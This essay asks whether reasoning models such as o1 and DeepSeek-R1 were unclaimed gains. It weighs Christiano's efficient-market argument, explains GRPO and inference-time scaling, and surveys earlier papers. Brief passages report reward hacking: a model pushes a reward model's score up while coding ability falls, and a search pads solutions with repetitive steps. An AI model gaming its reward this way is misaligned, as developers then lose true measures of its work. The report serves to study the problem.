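# Were reasoning models untapped slack? Reinforcement learning for reasoning, inference-time scaling and the efficient-market argument

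## What does the efficient-market argument predict about a new AI technique?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing, sometimes at great length, before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), placed the full model, o1, in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, because of a change of method and not a large increase in training compute. Part of that method was already familiar. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison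 described the models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick, which researchers had published in May 2022. This led to the suspicion that the gain was slack, meaning that developers could have achieved it earlier with the models and knowledge they already had.

Whether reasoning models were untapped slack bears on an older dispute about how AI progresses. On one view, competitors use up visible slack early and in small pieces, because many well-funded groups are looking for it. This is called the efficient-market argument, after a common view in finance that an obvious bargain never lasts because traders buy it until the price has risen. If OpenAI found a large amount of visible slack in 2024, some part of the argument needs revising.

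### How developers build and run a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question.

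Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. Developers may train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning training, the stage behind o1, is reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer, leads to a verifiably correct answer. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. Without a chain of thought, it would have to produce 408 directly.

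Inference means running a finished model. The developer pays for pretraining once and for inference every time someone asks a question. Models generate text piece by piece, so a chain of thought twenty times as long as the answer makes the reply roughly twenty times as expensive to produce. Inference-time scaling means deliberately spending more on each question by letting the model write longer chains of thought or make more attempts.

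Compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a training run might take 10^25 of them. Researchers can also use compute to compare different kinds of improvements. If a new post-training method raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 60%, and reaching 60% without the method would have taken ten times the pretraining compute, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

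Slack is a gain in AI capability that existing models, compute and knowledge would already allow but that nobody has yet taken. (Many writers call this "overhang.") Suppose the method above would have delivered its full 20-point gain on a 2022 base model, at a price developers could afford and with ideas already in print, but nobody applied it until 2024. Then there were 20 points of slack on that test for two years. Suppose instead that the method would have raised the 2022 model's score only from 40% to 41%, and that the full gain required the stronger base model of 2024. Then there was only one point of slack in 2022, even if many papers had already described the method.

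### A worse version comes first

The usual form of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) covers a much broader subject than any one training technique. Christiano asked whether artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across nearly all mental work, would look like a breakthrough inside a small group or a continuous acceleration spread over many. He thought acceleration was more likely, and made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

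The argument is that, for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. Many people are trying to build the thing, and the slightly worse version is worth almost as much to them, so somebody builds it first. The same logic applies to that version and to each version before it, so results improve in small increments.

Christiano also made the argument in terms of money. If a group could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and collect six months of extraordinary profits. Investors who see this will fund the earlier AI rather than wait.

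Three years later, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a long online chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In the debate and the comments around it, Christiano relied more on history. He argued that when something is obviously very valuable, many people work on it, often by several routes at once. In fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures, and he saw no good reason for AI to be an exception. He said anyone who expects AI to jump should be able to find comparable jumps in solar panels, rockets or semiconductors.

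The prediction depends on how much has already been spent on a field. Christiano agreed that a newcomer can dramatically improve something that hardly anyone has spent money on, but he denied that this happens at the frontier of a well-funded field, because the leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit". He put spending on AI research at something like $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending to date were $100 billion and people then spent $1 trillion in a single year, because the field would have had no time to use up the easy gains at the new scale.

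Neither man was discussing reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so Christiano made no claim about o1, but his argument applies naturally to it. Someone who accepts his premises should expect crude versions of a valuable new technique to appear early and help a little, several groups to work on it in parallel, investment to grow after the early results, and no single release to be far better than the ones before it. Christiano was not certain of this. He gave a fast takeoff, in his own economic sense, a probability of about one in three, and conceded that big surprises make up a minority of technological progress. One surprising technique would therefore be evidence against his view without refuting it, and the evidence would be stronger if the surprise was large and the field crowded.

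Christiano's account of where overhangs come from matters for the reasoning case too. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to gradual progress was that humans are a short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees but can do enormously more. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so simple changes could unlock a lot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, compares this to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units. A company that watched its profits would never have got into that position. Whether AI developers before 2024 had neglected reasoning in the same way depends on what they were trying to do, which could in principle be established.

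### Two curves, and what happens behind closed doors

New techniques are a problem for any theory of smooth progress, since there was a time before each of them existed. Christiano dealt with this by drawing two curves, one for the established approach and one for the new one. A new approach is usually worse at first and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it has overtaken the old one. In a large field, people notice that it is improving faster and begin to invest a sizeable fraction of what the old approach receives, well before the curves cross. He thought this fitted solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning itself.

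Suppose the established approach scores 100 and improves by 10% a year, while the new one scores 20 and doubles every year. After two years the scores are 121 and 80, and after three they are 133 and 160. An observer who tracked both would have had about two years of warning. One who tracked only the best available system would have seen scores of 100, 110, 121 and then 160. Growth would have risen from 10% to 32% in the year of the crossing, and to 100% a year from then on. The two-curve model therefore allows for surprise, but only about the growth rate, and only for people who were not watching the weaker curve.

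Christiano allowed one exception, for secrecy. He thought that by 2021, when something seemed to appear suddenly, the usual reason was that a large private project had kept quiet about its work. A company might put twenty person-years into a system before announcing it, so outsiders would see a leap where the staff had seen steady progress. He believed that even this was becoming rarer. In the chat with Yudkowsky, he similarly said that products built on Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would become more useful smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

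The exception is reasonable, but it can be used to explain away too much. A few private companies develop the strongest language models and publish only part of their work, so a defender could attribute any public jump to gradual progress made in private. The developer's own record, where it is public, and the behaviour of rivals can help check such claims. Rivals matter because a technique that only one company had noticed is different evidence about the market from one that several companies were privately developing at the same time.

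### The objections of 2021

Yudkowsky wrote that one can always point to some earlier system afterwards, but he disputed the assumption that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. No earlier company had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001, although the engineering difference is tiny. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's leading Go players, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in computer Go.

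Some of these cases are more relevant to a training technique than others. Amazon and Bitcoin gained from being where everybody else already was, which has no counterpart in a test score. AlphaGo is closer, but Christiano replied that Go had been a backwater where individual programmers set the standard until a large laboratory arrived with far more money. His view predicts a jump in that situation. Yudkowsky also offered a comparison very close to the o1 case, an AI system that hardly works until somebody mentions the right trick, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a neural network in a manageable range. Christiano answered that this happens "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota" (the state of the art). This is one of his clearest commitments on a case like o1, which was a state-of-the-art system when OpenAI announced it.

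The examples reflected a disagreement about secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel defines as things that people could know but few do. Yudkowsky took Christiano to be describing a world without secrets, where everyone with money already knows the decisive path, so nobody can spend $1 billion on it before somebody else has spent $100 million. Yudkowsky thought the real world was much patchier. Many firms were investing in better software while DeepMind worked on Go, but no other team of about fifteen people with that kind of corporate hardware was building a system like AlphaGo. He argued that advances often come where investment is too thin for efforts to overlap.

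Yudkowsky made the same point with financial markets. In September 2021, prices tied to Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer, were falling sharply, several weeks after he had read about its troubles. Far more people can trade shares than can build AI systems, so if even traders react late, he saw little reason to expect AI developers to be early. Christiano replied that the broad market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after a drift of 2.5% over the previous fortnight, and left readers to draw their own lesson. Yudkowsky agreed that 2% was close to noise and said he had meant the larger swings in prices closer to Evergrande. The episode is weak evidence either way, since one firm's troubles, picked out because its price had just moved, cannot show how often markets are late.

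The most awkward objection came from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who asked where a "field" begins and ends. When a start-up beats the large companies, a follower of Christiano can say that the start-up's particular problem was uncrowded, but could also have drawn the boundary around software as a whole, which was crowded. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers flew, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Kosoy worried that people can always choose the boundary after seeing the result. Similarly, language models were an extremely crowded field in 2023, but reinforcement learning on long chains of thought may not have been.

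Christiano replied that he was willing to look at particular start-ups that had made fast and unpredictable technical progress, but he thought they were rare and responsible for a very small share of progress overall. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art "for a task people care a lot about". This second point answers Kosoy better than the first, because it ties the boundary to the task, and we can settle which tasks people care about without knowing which technique will win. Developers and their customers plainly cared about mathematics and programming before September 2024.

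Kosoy raised two further points that still hold after the reply. First, smooth expectations don't imply smooth outcomes. An efficient financial market leaves no predictable profit, but prices still jump when news arrives. Similarly, a new technique could bring a large gain even if competitors had overlooked no visible opportunity. Second, she suspected that the causation might run backwards, with many small, profitable improvements attracting many workers to a field. The number of workers would then be evidence about the improvements available today, but only weak evidence about whether a large one remains to be found.

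### Steps and changes of slope

Kosoy expected a new idea to mostly change the rate of progress, since the first working version tends to be only slightly better than what it replaces. That puts her closer to Christiano than the tone of the debate suggests, and it makes the definition of "discontinuous" important. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* applies the word to both a sudden rise in capability and a sudden rise in its rate of change, but it is better to separate the two when discussing reasoning models.

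A step is a sudden jump in a measured quantity, well beyond what its earlier trend predicts. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a step by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, if the best score on a test has been rising by 5 points a year and a new model raises it from 50 to 70 on the day of its release, the 20-point jump equals four years of progress.

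A change of slope is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, without a large jump at any one moment. If the score again starts at 50, but the trend rises from 5 points a year to 15, the best score after two years is 80, compared with 60 on the old trend. The gap is again 20 points, but with frequent small releases the public never sees a jump. When releases are rare, a change of slope can be mistaken for a jump, because a developer may improve privately at the faster rate and publish only at the end of the second year.

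Christiano's estimate for Go measures progress in years ahead of trend, and the result counted against his own side. He took the old rate of improvement to be about 200 points a year in Elo, the rating system used in chess, and put the self-taught successor to AlphaGo about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress at the old rate, but it took about five, so the program was 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those years to heavier computing during play (as in inference-time scaling) and some to ratings inflated by self-play, and he settled on about ten. Yudkowsky objected to an earlier version of the calculation that used "stones", the handicap unit in Go, because somebody looking back can always find a scale on which the past looks predictable. The same problem can arise with AI benchmarks, and choosing the measure and the trend before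 looking at the new result guards against it.

How often discontinuities happen is uncertain. AI Impacts considers the base rate across technologies extremely low. Katja Grace and her colleagues there examined 38 historical trends and found ten large and robust discontinuities, though they had looked for trends likely to contain one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for that selection and estimated the rate at 24%.

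### Five checks

The premises and the objections reduce to five questions about reasoning training, and the answers depend on one another. For example, if the gain was not possible earlier, no one could have neglected it.

1. Was the gain possible earlier? This needs a demonstration, or a good argument, that reasoning training would have worked on older base models with the compute and methods of the time. Failing that, there was no slack, and the efficient-market argument has nothing to explain.

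2. Was it visible? The argument covers gains that competitors had reason to expect. A gain that nobody suspected is a secret in Thiel's sense, and it supports Yudkowsky's picture of the world without showing that anyone overlooked an obvious bargain. Dated publications are the best evidence here.

3. Was it neglected? Christiano assumes that many people are trying. One has to look at how many groups worked on the problem before September 2024, and with how much money compared with what success was worth. A long list of failed attempts would point to a technical obstacle. A short list, on a task that everybody cared about, would look more like the company without a sales department.

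4. Was it large for its cost? Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would not be surprised to see research return ten times its cost in a case picked because it had worked, and that a return far above the outlay would surprise him. Compute gives a rough version of the sum. If a method costs 5% of a pretraining run and matches the effect of a run ten times as large, it replaces nine extra runs at a twentieth of the price of one, a ratio of 180. The ratio flatters the method, because it leaves out salaries and every experiment that failed.

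5. Did it arrive in a step? The measure has to be one that people were already tracking, with a trend fixed beforehand. A change of slope is what the two-curve model predicts and costs Christiano nothing. A jump worth several years of progress counts against him, unless the developer's own records show a gradual climb and rivals turn out to have been climbing too.

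## How do reasoning training and inference-time scaling improve answers?

Two of the five checks depend on how the methods work. Whether reasoning training was possible earlier depends on what it needs from the base model, and whether the gain could have come in small steps depends on how the gain grows with spending.

### One round of reasoning training

A developer starts with a question that has a known answer, say a competition problem whose answer is 204, and has the model attempt it several times. The model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the attempts differ. A simple program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 204 and 0 otherwise, without grading the working. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so that the chains of thought that ended in 204 become slightly more probable and the others slightly less. It repeats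 this thousands of times with other questions.

The rule for the adjustment is the policy gradient. Write π(o | q) for the probability that the model writes output o in reply to question q, r(o) for the reward, and J for the average reward. Then:

∇J = average over sampled outputs of (r(o) − b) × ∇ log π(o | q)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π(o | q) is the change that makes output o more probable. The formula averages these changes, weighting each by how well its output did. J is a sum over every output the model could write, which is too many to compute. The logarithm makes an estimate possible. Because ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, ∇J can be written as an average over the model's own outputs, and a handful of attempts is enough to estimate it. Subtracting the baseline b doesn't change the average, since the probabilities of all outputs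 must still sum to 1, but a good choice of b makes the estimate much less noisy.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed a cheap baseline, the average reward of all the attempts at the same question. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It replaces the bracket in the formula with an "advantage":

A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

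Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three are correct. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77. The advantages sum to zero, so training moves probability from the five failures to the three successes. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so each success gets more weight when successes are rarer.

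If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. The method mainly requires a base model that sometimes answers correctly. With 16 attempts at each question, a model that succeeds 20% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 97% of questions. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 15%, and at 0.1% it is below 2%. Training a weak base model on hard questions would waste most of the compute, although a developer could start with easier ones.

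GRPO also limits how far each round can move the model. It caps the ratio between an output's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it. With a cap of 1.2, the training objective stops increasing once a correct output is 1.2 times as probable as before. GRPO also adds a small penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

GRPO is a simplification of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually gets its baseline from a second neural network about as large as the model being trained. Dropping that network saves a lot of memory, but GRPO probably wasn't essential. Researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company where GRPO originated, compared the two algorithms on a mathematics test, using only one fairly small model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's own results also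 suggest that the algorithm mattered less than the conditions in which it was used. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues used it to raise their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A year later, DeepSeek used the same algorithm and got a far larger gain.

### R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone

Most leading developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. DeepSeek is the main exception, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in September.

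DeepSeek's researchers first trained R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates human answers because they suspected that human solutions, which often leave out the checking and the false starts, would narrow what the model tried. They used a short prompt to tell the model to reason before answering. Rule-based programs gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. The programs compared final answers in mathematics with a reference and ran submitted code on test cases. For the later R1 model, the researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

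Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the qualifying exam that OpenAI had used for o1. The average score of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

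R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. This probably happened because longer attempts were correct more often, so training made them more likely. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers described one passage, in which the model interrupted itself to recheck its algebra, as an "aha moment". Some of the sudden change happened because, at step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, which made both length and performance jump.

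The 62-point rise overstates what reasoning training added, because few people would use a base model for mathematics without any post-training. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2% on the same exam. Compared with that model, the gain was about 39 points, which is still very large.

Leaked test questions could also have inflated the scores. DeepSeek deleted any pretraining text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledged that this can't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad gives a cleaner comparison because it came after the base model's July 2024 data cutoff. DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1-Zero scored 88.1%, so leakage can't explain most of the gain. R1-Zero had no human demonstrations during reinforcement learning,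 but the researchers noted that its base model had already seen a lot of worked reasoning in the mathematics and code it was pretrained on. They also noticed that the pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek had less success with two more elaborate ideas, process reward models and tree search. A process reward model is a second neural network that scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. In tree search, a program tries several continuations at each point and pursues the most promising. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because, over a long training run, a model learns to score well without answering well, which is called reward hacking. The researchers documented a case in a different setting, where the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on competitive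 programming fell. To choose between branches, tree search has to predict from a partial answer whether the finished one will be right. The researchers found this hard because a long chain of thought often revises what came earlier.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the researchers alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. They first trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, most of them rewritten from R1-Zero's own correct solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, they collected about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model, and trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them. A final round of reinforcement learning combined questions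 with checkable answers and reward models for helpfulness and safety. To limit reward hacking, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps.

| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | ArenaHard (general chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 77.0 |
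| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 2,029 | 92.3 |

The later stages did much more for general chat than for mathematics, where R1 finished only two points above R1-Zero. The most informative row is Dev3, a base model that only imitated good chains of thought and matched R1-Zero on the AIME. The difficult part was therefore finding those chains, which the base model could learn from quite easily. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. That is close to a claim of slack, but their evidence comes from a December 2024 base model and doesn't show how much potential earlier models had.

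### Three ways to spend more on a question

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. It can use the extra text to store intermediate results, check them and abandon an approach that isn't working. R1 writes short chains for easy questions and long ones for hard questions, although DeepSeek still saw it overthink simple questions. Longer chains cost the user more money and take longer to generate, because each token depends on the ones before it.

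Another way is to make many attempts at once and pick the best, which is called best-of-N. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.05 and N = 50, that is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Best-of-N reaches this success rate only if something can recognise the right answer.

The checker is the weak point, especially on hard problems. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, then among 50 attempts it will pass about 2.5 correct answers and one wrong one, which is tolerable. If the chance is only 0.1%, a developer might make 1,000 attempts, and the checker would pass about one correct answer and 20 wrong ones.

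In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each question and measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt got right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This comparison favours repeated attempts, because the successful fixes were identified using the benchmark's own grading tests, which a programmer facing a new bug wouldn't have. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a stronger model. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

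Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts was multiplied by the same factor. The formula above helps explain why. Suppose a test has four equal-sized groups of questions, which the model gets right once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts respectively. Each tenfold increase in attempts then raises the number of questions solved at least once by roughly one group.

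Some of the coverage on mathematics was probably luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got the right answer on 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, but it probably can't reason its way through most competition problems. Many answers are short numbers that a model can eventually hit by chance. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those came from a much stronger model working on grade-school problems.

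When there is no checker, a developer can run the model many times and return the most common answer, a method called majority voting. This removes scattered mistakes but not systematic ones. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 45% of the time and various other wrong answers the rest of the time, three votes will sometimes pick the right answer, but 1,000 votes will almost always pick the most common wrong one. Brown and colleagues found this kind of ceiling on MATH. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But accuracy barely improved when voting or reward models chose the answer, rising from 40.5% to 41.4% at best, because these methods often failed to select the correct attempts.

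OpenAI got a similar result at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with a version of o1 that it had trained further on programming. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Choosing them at random from the model's attempts would have scored 156 points on average, while choosing them with test cases and a learned scoring function scored 213. With a limit of 10,000 submissions, the model needed no selection method because the contest's grader did the selecting, and the score rose to 362.

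### When extra inference beats a larger model

Instead of using more compute at inference, a developer could train a bigger model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options a month before OpenAI announced o1. It tested whether a version of Google's PaLM 2 could beat a model with about 14 times as many parameters on the MATH benchmark if both had the same total compute.

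Whether extra compute is better used for a larger model or for more inference depends partly on how much the developer will use the model. Pretraining takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes roughly 2 per parameter for each token the model generates. A model M times larger needs M times as much compute for both. If the developer keeps the small model and uses the difference for inference, each answer can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times the usual compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number processed in pretraining. For M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times the usual compute per answer. For R = 22, as in a heavily used product, it can use only about 16 times.

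Snell and colleagues used that budget in two ways. They fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers several times in a row, and they used a process reward model to guide a search through possible solutions. With either method, extra inference generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when R was small. The larger model usually won on hard questions or under heavy use. On the hardest fifth of questions, almost nothing they did with the small model helped. They concluded that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one, and that extra inference works best on problems already within the model's capabilities.

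Easy questions did best with revision alone, while hard ones did better with a mixture of fresh attempts and revisions. Choosing the right mix for each difficulty level matched or beat ordinary best-of-N with up to four times less compute. The saving is somewhat overstated, because it excludes the compute used to sort questions by difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at each one. In the comparison with the larger model, that model also got only a single attempt.

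Their failures resemble DeepSeek's. More intensive search against the process reward model eventually made results worse, because it found solutions that scored well for bad reasons, such as padding with repetitive steps. The revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so choosing among the versions required a vote or a checker.

Later work also found that the best inference strategy depends on circumstances. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen strategy beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a 500-question version of MATH, but the best strategy varied greatly with the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models and found no strategy that was best in every case.

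### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one against training compute and one against test-time compute. Both put compute on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. If a tenfold increase adds 20 points, going from 30% to 50% takes 10 times the original compute, and reaching 70% takes 100 times. The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

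Epoch AI argues that the compute axis of OpenAI's training chart shows only the compute used for reasoning training, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 on badly incomplete pretraining runs. This reading is more plausible than that of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which took the chart to represent the older approach of improving a model through more pretraining. On Epoch AI's reading, the chart is rare evidence of how reasoning training scales. OpenAI put no amounts on either the training or the inference axis, so the charts don't show how much inference compute would substitute for a given amount of training compute. A commenter on the forum post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that the two axes probably cover very different scales, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars once on training but not on each answer.

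The charts suggest that the gain was divisible, a property that Christiano's efficient-market argument relies on. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's reasoning-training budget would apparently have got a worse model, but still a useful one. The charts don't show how low the line starts for a weaker base model, or how much work OpenAI needed before the method gave a smooth line at all.

### Why each method makes the other more useful

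Training raises the success rate of each attempt, so fewer attempts are needed. If that rate rises from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success falls from 230 to 22. Voting benefits even more, because the right answer may overtake a common mistake and become the most common answer, after which extra votes help.

Reasoning training also makes longer chains of thought more useful. Snell and colleagues noted that asking existing models to correct their own mistakes did little to improve their reasoning, so they had to train models to do it. R1-Zero learned to check and revise its work from rewards for correct answers alone. Without this ability, a model given ten times as many tokens may write more text without giving better answers.

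Inference-time scaling also improves training. A model learns from reasoning training only on questions it sometimes gets right, so more attempts and longer chains make harder questions usable. Attempts that pass a checker can also become training material. DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning examples were, in effect, the output of a very large best-of-N run, and the base model trained to imitate them could then produce in one attempt answers that had previously taken several. In August 2024, Snell and colleagues had suggested, as future work, a loop that feeds inference outputs back into training.

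## Which of the ideas were already published before 2024?

Whether competitors could see the slack depends on what researchers had published before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The model combined reasoning training with inference-time scaling, and papers on both go back to 2021 and 2022.

Knowing that o1 worked makes it too easy to find earlier versions of the idea, as Yudkowsky complained about precursors in general, and to ignore ideas from the same years that led nowhere. Each paper should be judged by what a competitor could reasonably have concluded from it when it came out.

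### Buying performance at inference

The first clear measurement of the trade-off between training and inference compute came in April 2021, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. An AlphaZero agent looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves, so a larger tree means more inference compute. Jones trained every agent with trees of 64 positions and then tested some of them with trees of 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut inference compute about fifteenfold without losing strength. An agent with a hundredth of the training compute could therefore keep up by using about 225 times as much inference compute.

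Jones's Hex project took only about 500 hours of training on rented graphics cards, and some leading researchers knew about it. Jones credited the idea for the measurement to Jared Kaplan, lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on how language models improve with size, and thanked Paul Christiano for his comments. But Hex has fixed rules and a program can tell who has won, while a language model answering a question has neither advantage. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted one general curve to many kinds of scaling data, and its example with inference compute on the horizontal axis reused Jones's Hex data.

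OpenAI published a language-model version in October 2021, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al.). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps each. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on worked solutions, had them write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain the researchers compared to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

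They also estimated, by naive extrapolation, that with fine-tuning alone a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. When they trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without written working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions generated per problem up to 400, then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

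In that experiment, the answer key was used to train only the verifier. The model that wrote the solutions learned by imitating people and was not rewarded for correct answers. Using the correctness labels to train that model too would have given OpenAI something close to reasoning training three years before o1.

Chain-of-thought prompting followed early in 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, which led the model to write out its own steps for new questions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, later used the published scores to estimate the benefit. On GSM8K, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than from growing to 540 billion parameters, a compute-equivalent gain of about nine. The prompt needed no training, but each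 answer took up to ten times as much compute. The estimate is probably too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, and newer models gave much lower figures.

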